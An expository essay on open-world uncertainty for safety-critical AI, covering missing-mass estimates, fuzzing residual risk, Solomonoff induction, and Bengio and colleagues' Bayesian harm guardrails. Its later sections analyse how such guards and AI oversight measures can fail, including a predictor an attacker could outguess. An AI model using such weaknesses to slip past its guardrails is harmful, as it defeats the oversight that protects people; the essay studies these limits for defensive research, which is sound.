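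In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) studied how these mixtures, which allow endlessly many categories, behave when the data come from a fixed number of them. They proved that for many common kinds of data, the probability of the correct number never settles at 1, however much data arrives. Biologists use such models to count animal populations. In one example, the data were genetic samples from 216 impalas, which belong to two subspecies. Officials may rely on studies like this when they make conservation policy.

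When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four categories, the software typically found four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones. The prior on partitions explains why. With a = 1, the prior probability that 1,000 objects are all of one kind is 1/1,000, slightly lower than the 1/999 probability that 999 are of one kind and the remaining one is on its own. Both probabilities shrink together as the data grow, so the simpler sorting never becomes the more probable one under the prior. The data may not rule out the extra category either, because a category with a single member can fit that member about as well as the large category does.

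Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model rather than a defect in it. In many cases, the model's estimate of the overall spread of measurements does converge quickly to the truth. To estimate the number of categories, one can put a prior directly on that number, though Miller and Harrison warn that the answer is then likely to be sensitive to errors elsewhere in the model.

*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to more priors. Miller and Harrison had also conjectured that the problem could persist even if the modeller learns a from the data. But Ascolani and Lijoi (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that for a class of finite mixtures, learning a this way does lead to the correct number.

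A new category in the drone's software is therefore weak evidence that the drone has encountered a new kind of object. An alarm that sounds for every new category may keep sounding for slightly unusual helicopters.

### Estimating what is missing

One can also estimate the probability of a new kind without any prior. The method comes from Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma codes during the Second World War. To set up the machine, an operator picked a three-letter sequence from a book that listed them all. Operators tended to choose entries that others had used before, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the next choice was to be one he had already seen. His assistant I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

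The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds not yet observed. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If five of the drone's 1,000 sightings are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 5/1,000 = 0.005. This works because if one sighting is removed from the log at random, its kind is missing from the other 999 exactly when it is one of those five, which has a chance of five in 1,000.

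Zabell credits Turing with noticing that the number of kinds seen once, the number seen twice, and so on are informative. The Dirichlet process does not use these counts. Statisticians later used such counts to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, worked out how far the estimate can be trusted. On average it is slightly too high, by at most 1/n. In any particular sample of n observations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass M₀ and the estimate G₀ satisfy

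M₀ ≤ G₀ + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ) / n).

The bound holds whatever the kinds are, however many there are and however common each is, as long as the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But it is weak for small samples. With 1,000 sightings, the bound at 95% confidence adds 29 percentage points to the estimate, so the drone's operator can be 95% confident only that the missing mass is below 30%. She would need about 850,000 sightings to reduce that margin to one percentage point.

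She can do better by splitting the log. She lists the kinds in the first 500 sightings, then counts how many of the last 500 are not on the list, treating each as a failure, as in the test of the self-driving car. If there are none, the missing mass is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, and if there are two, it is below 1.3%. These bounds also require the sightings to be independent draws from one distribution.

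### Walley's bag of marbles

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, takes a different approach and does not settle on a single probability. He considers a bag of marbles whose contents are completely unknown, and wants the answers not to depend on how one divides the possible colours into categories. De Morgan's rule does not meet this requirement, because a longer list of known kinds increases t and changes every probability.

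Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a whole set of priors and reports the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. For a colour that has come up n_c times in n draws, the range is from n_c/(n + s) to (n_c + s)/(n + s). The number s is the weight of the priors, measured in imaginary draws, and the upper end assumes that all the imaginary draws were of the colour in question. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2. A colour that has never come up has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of

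s / (n + s).

Before the first draw, the range is from 0 to 1, which fairly describes knowing nothing. After 1,000 draws with s = 2, its upper end is 0.002.

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, collect several objections to the model. After a single red marble, it gives red a probability of at least 1/(1 + s) on the next draw. That is a half or a third when s is 1 or 2, which seems high. The model also gives the same probability range to the next marble being a particular new colour, such as purple, as to the next marble being any new colour. The upper end of the range for a new colour does not depend on how many colours have come up so far, a weakness the Dirichlet process shares.

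Their alternative represents the unknown probabilities as segments of a wheel, one for each category. The n observations divide the wheel into n equal slices. A slice between two observations of the same category belongs to that category, but a slice between observations of different categories could contain a new one. If k categories have appeared, k slices lie between different categories, so the upper probability of seeing a new category is k/n. One particular new category can occupy only one of these slices, so its upper probability is 1/n.

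The methods differ most when there are many rare kinds. Suppose two drones have each logged 1,000 sightings. The first has seen 8 kinds, of which 5 appeared once. The second has seen 200 kinds, of which 100 appeared once. The probability that the next sighting is of a new kind comes out as follows:

| Method | 8 kinds, 5 seen once | 200 kinds, 100 seen once |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, a = 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
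| Pitman-Yor process, a = 1, d = 0.5 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.5% | 10% |
| Walley's upper probability, s = 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Coolen and Augustin's upper probability | 0.8% | 20% |

For the second drone, Walley's upper probability is a fiftieth of the Good-Turing estimate. Walley's figure is an upper limit only for people whose priors have the weight s, so a safety case can't treat it as a guarantee about the world. Of these five, only the Good-Turing estimate has a guarantee about the true missing mass, and that guarantee is loose.

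### Looking for bugs as if they were beetles

Software testers have used missing-mass estimates on real systems, so the accuracy of these estimates can be checked. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program and detects crashes. After a long run without a crash, the tester wants to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will trigger a bug.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a species problem. Each input is a sample, and the pieces of code it runs are the species. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as a discovery, so the residual risk can't be higher than the probability of making a discovery. Testers can estimate that probability without knowing what the bugs are.

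The estimate tends to be too high when the fuzzer generates every input in the same way. One input can run a thousand pieces of code that no other input has reached, and the Good-Turing method counts each piece separately. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which the estimate after 100 inputs is 10.21, too large to be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input had reached. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate becomes 3%.

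They tested both methods on eight widely used programs. For the database program SQLite, the true probability of finding new code fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. Their estimate fell below that level after 7 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate did so after almost 6 hours. The true probability fell below one in ten thousand after five and a half hours, but the Good-Turing estimate did not fall that low in a day of testing.

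Lee and Böhme compared the estimates with the actual residual risk in four programs with known bugs. The Good-Turing estimate was off by 124 to 3,557 times the actual risk, and their own estimate was off by 39 to 348 times. Such errors waste a tester's time but are on the safe side, because the actual risk is lower than the estimate.

With adaptive sampling, the error can change direction. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to produce more inputs. The chance of finding a given bug therefore rises during the test, but the log still consists mostly of inputs from before the rise. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring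 the actual risk down to that level.

Böhme and colleagues developed corrections for this and wrote that engineers could use them to stop testing with confidence. But Lee and Böhme later found that one existing correction, which restarts the estimate as the test goes on, gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. Another, which makes a separate estimate for each stored input, gave estimates that were too high by a factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme's own version of it reduced that factor to about 33.

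### How often, but not how bad

These methods all assume that future observations will resemble past ones. Exchangeability means that the order of the observations carries no information, so a log that starts in the countryside and ends in a city must be as probable as the same sightings shuffled. A drone's 1,000 sightings from winter give no basis for estimating what it will encounter during a balloon festival. An AI system that changes its behaviour as it learns has the same problem as the adaptive fuzzer, because its new behaviour changes what it encounters next.

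Even an accurate estimate measures only how often something new appears. A missing mass of 0.005 could consist entirely of kites and large birds, or it could include one object that would bring the drone down. An operator who knows nothing more can treat every new kind as dangerous. The safety bound then cannot fall below the missing mass, just as it cannot fall below any other leftover probability. This minimum is high, since at 0.005 per sighting, the chance of meeting at least one new kind in the next 100 sightings is 39%.

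*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* suggests using such rules to predict new technologies, and mentions that Nick Bostrom has compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom worries that one of the inventions might devastate civilisation. De Morgan's urn gives the probability that the next invention is of a new kind, but does not distinguish harmless new kinds from dangerous ones.

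### What a new kind can be like

In the restaurant scheme, a new table is only a number until the model gives it properties. Hansen and Pitman (2000) describe the general form in *Prediction rules for exchangeable sequences related to species sampling*. The next value either repeats an earlier one or is a new value drawn from the base measure, a fixed distribution on a given space. The modeller chooses both the base measure and the space before any data arrive.

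Suppose the drone's model describes each kind of object by its typical speed and the typical strength of its radar return, and also gives each object a position. When the balloon appears, the model can open a new category for something slow with a faint return. This improves on the open-universe model, which could not predict that the balloon would drift. But if the modeller chose a base measure that covers only speeds from 20 to 300 metres per second, the range for aircraft, none of the endlessly many possible categories will have a typical speed as low as the balloon's 5 metres per second.

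A wider range of speeds solves that problem but adds no new properties. The drone's model can give a balloon only a position, a speed and a radar return, but some balloons are tethered to the ground by a long cable. A drone that passes 200 metres below a tethered balloon keeps the required 150 metres from it but may still fly into the cable.

Zabell's partitions need no base measure because they use only the relation "of the same kind as". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered building a theory on that relation but set it aside as too complicated for the time. Without a base measure, though, the model assigns no properties to a new kind, so the drone could predict that something new might appear but not how it would move.

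Someone also has to decide which observations belong to the same category. Coolen and Augustin give an example with one red, three blue and two green marbles. Their method gives an upper probability of 50% that the next marble will be a new colour. If one of the blue marbles turns out to be purple and the observer also separates light from dark shades, all six marbles are different, and the upper probability rises to 100%. If a radar can't tell a tethered balloon from a free one, both go in the same category, and the first tethered balloon's cable will not count as anything new.

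## Priors over programs that can define new concepts

A nonparametric prior can add a category for the tethered balloon, but it can't represent the balloon's cable, because the list of properties is fixed. One way to relax this restriction is to put the prior on programs. A program can define a new function from old ones and then use it to define others, so a model that generates programs can also generate properties and laws that its author never wrote down.

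### Building a concept from parts

In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum treat a concept as a function in Church, a probabilistic programming language. Their main example is tug-of-war. Each player's strength is drawn from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and in any match each player has a 10% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength. They write strength and laziness as functions, then use these to define the strength of a team and, from that, the winner of a match. The definitions work for teams of any size and for players nobody has listed. If Bob and a partner beat two other people, Bob's expected strength rises from 10 to about 11. If his team of three beats a team of six, it rises to about 13.

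In this example, people wrote the definitions. To learn a concept, a second program assembles candidate definitions at random from the basic functions and any already defined, and Bayesian updating favours the candidates that fit the data. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum applied this idea to relations between objects in 2008, and others have applied it to number words and handwritten characters.

Suppose the drone's language has eight building blocks, and the generating program picks each one with equal probability. It could then produce this definition:

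```
tethered(a) = exists g: always: distance(position(a), g) ≤ c
```

In words, there is a point g on the ground from which the object a never gets further away than c. The definition takes seven choices ("exists g", "always", "≤", "distance", "position(a)", "g" and "c"), so its prior is (1/8)⁷ = 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million. If the best rival explanation has a prior close to 1 but assigns each new radar position half the probability that the tether explanation does, the two are equally probable after 21 sweeps. After 31, the tether is about a thousand times as probable. Once the model has stored "tethered" as a ninth building block, later definitions can use it with a single choice.

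However, "tethered" is an abbreviation for a definition in the old vocabulary. The model could already express the idea, and the new word only makes it more probable. The definition also describes the balloon's motion but not the cable. A longer program could define the straight line from g to the balloon using their positions, but it could not make that line something a drone can hit unless the language could already express collisions with things other than aircraft.

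Predicate invention goes further and adds a predicate that has no definition. Suppose a learner sees only which of ten objects stick together. A plain list of the results has 45 entries, one for each pair. A grammar that generates logical laws might produce two undefined predicates, p and q, and two laws: objects stick together if both are p, or if one is p and the other is q. Ten labels and two laws then replace the 45 entries. We would call the p objects magnets and the q objects iron. Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum used a similar approach in 2011 to explain how people could learn abstract theories of cause and effect.

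Although the learner was not told about magnetism, it was given "stick together", the division of the scene into objects, and a grammar in which laws have this form. Searching over so many possible programs is also extremely challenging, according to Goodman and colleagues, and the successes they list are mostly in domains small enough for a laboratory experiment.

### Every computable hypothesis at once

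Church can express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that gives every such distribution some prior probability, and Leonid Levin later made the method rigorous. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains the method and argues that it achieves less than its supporters hope.

The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. A hypothesis μ is a program that gives each string x a probability μ(x). To see where its weight comes from, imagine writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Solomonoff's prior M adds up all the hypotheses with these weights:

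M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and the method's main guarantees follow from it. If some computable hypothesis generates the data, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Another guarantee holds for every string, whatever generated it. Suppose a predictor loses one bit whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. Then M's total loss is at most K bits more than that of any hypothesis with a K-bit program.

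That result is strong for prediction but weaker for safety, because it limits the total loss but not when the losses occur or how much damage they do. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, M may make 1,000 predictions that each give probability 1/2 to an event that is certain to happen. It may instead make a single mistake and give such an event a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The weights also depend on the machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can simulate any other by using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each K. But that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. An engineer could build a universal machine that runs a chosen hypothesis when it reads a single 0, which gives the hypothesis a weight of at least one half, or one that requires a million-bit password to run the same hypothesis. Sterkenburg points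 out that for any particular string, the ratio between the probabilities from two such machines "can be literally anything". For any two versions of the predictor, there are also infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Supporters of Solomonoff's prior often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts this, because one can build the same family of predictors from weights with no obvious connection to program length. Dominance requires only that every hypothesis have nonzero weight, so it is unclear what simplicity adds.

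### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, for a reason that comes from an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam was criticizing Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for learning from experience. He required that such a rule eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer be able to follow it. He proved that no rule meets both conditions.

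The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. At each step, one computes the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. If this is above one half, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Take Laplace's rule of succession, with 0 and 1 as the two kinds of outcome:

| Step | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
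| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 43% |

Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit of 101010… more than an even chance, although a child would recognise the pattern. Adding the alternating pattern as a hypothesis repairs the rule, but the repaired rule is another computable predictor, and the same procedure produces a new sequence that defeats it. The procedure runs the predictor and then picks a bit that the predictor gave no more than an even chance, so each sequence it produces is computable.

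Solomonoff's approach satisfies Putnam's first condition and fails the second. The simplest version mixes all computable hypotheses, but no program can list exactly those, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Levin's framework therefore also admits programs that stop producing output. A computer can list this larger class and can approximate the mixture M from below, by running more programs for longer, with a running total that never falls. M then belongs to the class of hypotheses it mixes, so it seems to escape Putnam's argument.

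Sterkenburg shows that the escape fails when M is used to predict. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall if the numerator and denominator both keep rising. If a computer could approximate this ratio from below, one could again construct a sequence that it keeps predicting wrongly. One writes 1s until the approximation gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then writes a 0 and repeats. This sequence is computable, so M should learn it, yet the predictor is wrong at every 0.

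Only a weaker kind of approximation remains, one that eventually converges but gives no way to tell how close it is. A drone can't wait forever, so its software has to stop at some point and use the current value. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's recipe defeats. More powerful imaginary computers don't help, because the same argument works at each higher level. Sterkenburg concludes, as in the earlier *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), that there is no universal prediction method.

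The sequences in the proof are contrived, and a balloon's movement doesn't depend on what the drone's software predicts. But an attacker with a copy of the software could compute its predictions and then do whatever it rates less likely. It also isn't certain that nature follows a computable hypothesis at all. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, statisticians' limits on what they can compute don't apply to nature.

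Even if a computer could run M, M's alphabet of observations would stay fixed. It consists of 0 and 1, and someone decides in advance what each bit records. If the bits encode radar sweeps, some programs in the mixture may simulate a whole city, including the pedestrian under the falling drone. But radar data can't distinguish a program in which the drone hits her from one in which it misses her. A safety specification would also need to refer to a variable labelled "injury", and nothing gives any of the program's internal variables that label.

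### Asking a language model for the missing variable

People who hear that a tug-of-war player has hurt his shoulder use what they already know about shoulders to add the injury to their picture of the match, rather than searching through every possible program. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tried to imitate this with a language model that writes a new probabilistic program for each situation.

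Llama-3.1-70B first translated the story and the questions into code that called functions not yet defined. Then it wrote down background knowledge that might be relevant, listed which variables depend on which, and wrote a program that defined the missing functions. Ordinary Bayesian inference in that program produced the answers. For a player who had pulled a shoulder muscle, one program gave the injury a 5% chance per match and multiplied the player's pulling strength by 0.7 afterwards.

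In three experiments, people and programs answered questions about the same short stories. The stories described who had beaten whom in tug-of-war, canoe racing and, in the first two experiments, a biathlon. The questions were about how strong the athletes were, how well they had performed in a particular match, and who would win the next one.

| What the story supplied | People who judged | Stories |
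|---|---|---|
| Full explanation of the causes | 78 | 18 |
| Names of the main causes only | 80 | 18 |
| Names of the causes, plus a new remark by another participant | 20 | 9 |

Another 20 people wrote the remarks after being asked for news that would change their own predictions. They mentioned injuries, energy drinks and sleepless nights. A fixed tug-of-war model has no variable for any of these, so Wong and colleagues had no handwritten model for comparison in that experiment.

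In all three experiments, the programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Overall, they also agreed with people better than Llama did when it answered directly or reasoned in words first, although Llama did about as well as the programs on the biathlon. The gap was largest for the stories with new remarks. Without a program, Llama tended to overreact to surprises. For example, one loss by a fast runner was often enough to change its answer about who was faster.

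Wong and colleagues also found that Llama was good at rearranging functions from the example programs in its instructions but struggled to invent basic ones. It couldn't handle remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it functions for "before" and "after". Much stronger language models have appeared since, and they may well invent such functions themselves.

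The experiments also measured agreement with people rather than with the world, a difficulty that a better language model would not remove. A finished program had to run and return answers, but nobody checked whether a pulled muscle actually reduces a player's strength by 30%. The system also writes each program from scratch. The old program had no catch-all hypothesis that could give up part of its probability as a prior for the new program, so the two can't be compared on a common scale.

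### A robot that tests its guesses

A robot can check some of its guesses by looking. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a system that adds missing objects, attributes and action effects to a household robot's model as hypotheses. The robot starts with a map of the furniture and a list of actions such as opening, picking up and placing. When someone asks for an orange plate, the system compares the request with the model and finds that the model contains no plate and no predicate "orange". A language model, GPT-4.1, then proposes hypotheses, each with a condition for testing it:

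- There is a plate in the fridge. The robot must be at the fridge, with the door open.
- The plate is orange. The robot must be holding it.

The language model can also guess what an action does, for example that a certain button turns on the kitchen light. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and tests the guesses along the way. It gives most actions on an untested object ten times their usual penalty, which favors testing the object first. A model that interprets images evaluates the results of most tests. If a guess is wrong, the language model proposes another, and the robot makes a new plan.

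Xiao and colleagues tested the system in a simulated world of blocks and unlabelled machines, in five simulated houses, and with a real robot in a home. The real tasks included fetching a sugar-free drink, storing a remote control with a red button, and serving a heated chicken burger. They compared a formal planner, which searches for a sequence of actions by logical rules, with a language model that wrote the plans itself. The success rates were:

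| Setting | Planner | No additions to the model | Guesses taken as facts | Guesses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and machines | Formal | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| Blocks and machines | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Simulated houses | Formal | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| Simulated houses | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Formal | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| Real home | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

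Without additions, the formal planner never succeeded, because the goals involved things its model did not contain. In the real home, both planners succeeded in only 27% of trials when guesses were added without being tested. A robot that took its guesses as facts might put the first remote control it found in the cabinet without checking for a red button. Each method had only 15 real trials, so the difference between 93% and 87% is a single trial. The researchers also retried failed movements until they worked, so these figures measure planning rather than the robot's dexterity.

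In a separate demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It guessed that the plus button added 10 seconds, saw that the button added 5, and corrected its model before going on.

The system does extend its model while the robot is working, but the request has to name the missing concepts. "Orange" and "plate" enter the vocabulary because someone asked for an orange plate. The system therefore finds what the robot needs to succeed, but it can miss what could go wrong. If the drone's operator asks for a parcel to be delivered to a garden, such a system would look for the parcel and the garden, but nothing in the request would make it add a pedestrian. Xiao and colleagues also warn that their planner can be too optimistic when a decision is risky. It plans as if each test will succeed and deals with failure afterwards, and it accepts some guesses about the effects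 of actions without testing them.

Their system records each guess only as true, false or unknown. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead combines a language model's guesses about hidden objects and people's goals with Bayesian updating, so the planner can compare how likely the guesses are. That is closer to what a risk estimate requires, although the language model still determines which possibilities the planner considers.

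### A new proof for every version

A verifier can only prove things about the current version of a vocabulary, which is a fixed list even if later revisions add to it.

Suppose the drone's model contains aircraft and balloons on Monday, and a verifier proves that the drone never collides with either. On Tuesday, an engineer or a language model adds cables. A route under a balloon was safe in every possible world of Monday's model, but in some of Tuesday's worlds the drone hits a cable on that route. Monday's proof is still valid, but it covers only worlds without cables, and the operator no longer believes the real world is one of them. The set of states has changed, so someone has to extend the specification to cover cables and run the verifier again.

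Abbreviations are an exception, because adding a word such as "tethered" with a definition in the old vocabulary does not change the possible worlds. A proof that covers all of those worlds still holds. But a proof about probabilities may fail, because the new word makes some hypotheses easier to generate, which changes their priors.

An aircraft manufacturer that revises its model once a year may be able to produce a new proof each time. This is much harder for a system that revises its model while it works. The robot at the microwave changed its model between two presses of a button. If each version needed a proof, the robot would have to wait for the verifier to finish before pressing again. A drone that has just discovered cables must keep flying or land while it waits for a new proof, and the only proof it has assumes a world without cables.

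## What a verifier can certify about an open model

A proof needs a fixed vocabulary, but a model with a fixed vocabulary can still be open. It can contain many rival theories, loops with no limit on how often they run, or any number of aircraft. Verifiers can prove properties of all three, though each kind of proof rests on different assumptions.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and several theories of the world disagree about how dangerous it is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher. A majority vote could go wrong, because the right member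 may be in the minority.

Some theories fit the data better than others, and the one that predicts the most harm may be absurd, so we need a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to count. Bengio and colleagues prove two such rules correct. Both are meant for a guardrail, a program that refuses any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Each theory consists of a probability distribution over observations and a probability of harm for each action in each situation. The list of theories may be infinite, but it must include the true theory, with a prior probability above zero.

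The first rule is their Proposition 3.3. It requires that the observations be independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories make the same predictions. For each theory, one multiplies the posterior by the harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the highest product. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true theory | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
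| A rival | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Another rival | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |

The guard would use the first rival's 10%, which is above the true 2%. According to the proposition, this always works after some finite number of observations. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, and from then on a rival can only have a higher product if it predicts more harm. But the proposition doesn't give the number of observations needed, so a verifier can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

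Proposition 4.5 holds from the first observation and doesn't need independent draws, which matters for any system whose actions affect what it sees next. To build its set of plausible theories, one sorts the theories by posterior, highest first, and keeps a running total. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own share. With α = 0.1 and posteriors of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, the first two theories are in the set. The third is out because 6% is less than a tenth of the running total of 96%, and the fourth is out because 4% is less than a tenth of 100%. The guard uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

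The proposition requires that

α < δ × (prior of the true theory).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard never underestimates the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

The proof uses the number 1/(posterior of the true theory). Unlucky data can raise this number, but on average it doesn't rise. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that never offers an expected profit. Such a price has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise buying the share and waiting for that rise would make money on average. So the posterior of the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. While it stays above that level, the theory remains in the set, because the running total is never more than 1.

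### How low the threshold has to be

Suppose the prior gives a theory of K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, as in Solomonoff's method, and the true theory takes 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text. For 99% confidence, α must be below

0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻³³.

The set of plausible theories is always finite, but with a threshold this low, it could contain about 9 × 10³¹ theories even when the leading one has a posterior of one half. Bengio and colleagues list the search for the most cautious theory as an open problem.

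Nobody can look up the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true, so choosing α means assuming a limit on how complex the true theory is. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe, α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³.

A very low threshold also admits theories that nobody should act on. One example is the best theory of the drone's surroundings with an added clause that predicts a disaster if the drone turns left at noon tomorrow. Until then, this theory makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no data can lower its posterior relative to the original's. If the clause adds 30 bits to the theory's description, its posterior stays at about a billionth of the original's, which is far above the threshold, and the guard refuses the left turn. Similar theories predict disaster from turning right or from hovering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories may fit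 any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

### The exploding bandit

They tested the guards on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms, known as a bandit problem. Each arm has some of ten visible features. An unknown subset of these features is valuable, and each valuable feature adds 1 to an arm's average reward. There are therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about which features are valuable, all with the same prior. Rewards vary randomly around the average, and if a single reward is above a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, so it tends towards the dangerous ones. This imitates cases where what a user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

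Episodes lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes. With α close to 1, the guard rarely blocked an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guard that averages the predicted harm over all theories.

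In this experiment, the proposition guarantees 99% confidence only when α is below about 0.00001, and it guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. When α was large, the guard overestimated the harm far more often than the guarantee requires, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the harm.

Even a guard given the true theory didn't prevent frequent explosions when its threshold was 10%, because the threshold limits the risk of each action, not the risk of a whole flight. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93%.

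The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment measures how much is lost through caution but not what happens when the truth is missing. Bengio and colleagues illustrate that case with a separate example, in which a coin is fair but the model gives weight only to two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the model assigns the first theory about 4,800 times the probability of the second. The lead between heads and tails keeps changing forever, so the model becomes almost certain of each false theory infinitely often. If only one of the theories predicts harm, the guard's estimate may change with the lead.

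The δ in Proposition 4.5 therefore covers only the chance that the data happen to be misleading. The chance that the true hypothesis isn't on the list is additional, and enters as the e in p(1 − e) + e.

### A catch-all on the committee

A guard that includes "none of the above" in its set of plausible theories needs a posterior and a probability of harm for that hypothesis.

The catch-all's posterior depends on its likelihood, which is missing. One could give the catch-all the same likelihood as the explicit theories have together, which is the rule Sterkenburg and de Heide use for newcomers. Its posterior would then always equal its prior. Even a prior of one in a billion is far above 7.9 × 10⁻³³, so the catch-all would stay in the set permanently.

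The probability of harm is harder to certify. For any action, "none of the above" includes theories on which that action is certain to cause harm. If the guard allows for these theories, the highest probability of harm in the set is 100% for every action, so the guard refuses them all. Refusing every action isn't safe, because a drone in the air has to do something, and even hovering and landing are actions.

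Alternatively, the modeller can limit what the catch-all predicts, say to a 1% chance of harm. The guard can then permit actions again if its threshold is higher than that. But the catch-all is now an ordinary hypothesis about the world, that nothing missing from the list has more than a 1% chance of hurting anyone. Someone has to justify that hypothesis, and it may be false.

A finer limit would be more sensible, for example 1% for manoeuvres that the drone has flown thousands of times and 100% for new ones. But the model then has to define "new" in its own vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no term for pedestrians, a routine descent doesn't count as new when a pedestrian is standing underneath.

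A catch-all is less of a problem for a guard that averages over the theories. If the catch-all has a posterior of 1% and predicts certain harm, it adds at most one percentage point to the estimated probability of harm. A guard with a threshold of 10% can still approve some actions, but one with a threshold of one in a million again refuses everything.

### Partial theories and the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, because a theory that explains all the evidence would be too large to work with. These explanations would be similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. For example, "The motor may overheat, and then the drone will fall" doesn't require a theory of the wind. With such bounds, the prior might no longer have to give weight to a single theory that gets everything right. They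 list finding such bounds as an open problem and credit the idea to Bengio's 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, about whether enough computing power would help us design a provably safe AI.

The main later work comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called the Scientist AI. Its variables are true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, a much larger vocabulary than the drone's. "The falling drone injures a pedestrian" is a statement, so the system could give it a probability even if no engineer had declared a type for pedestrians. LawZero stresses that the system also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing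 without treating every claim as a fact.
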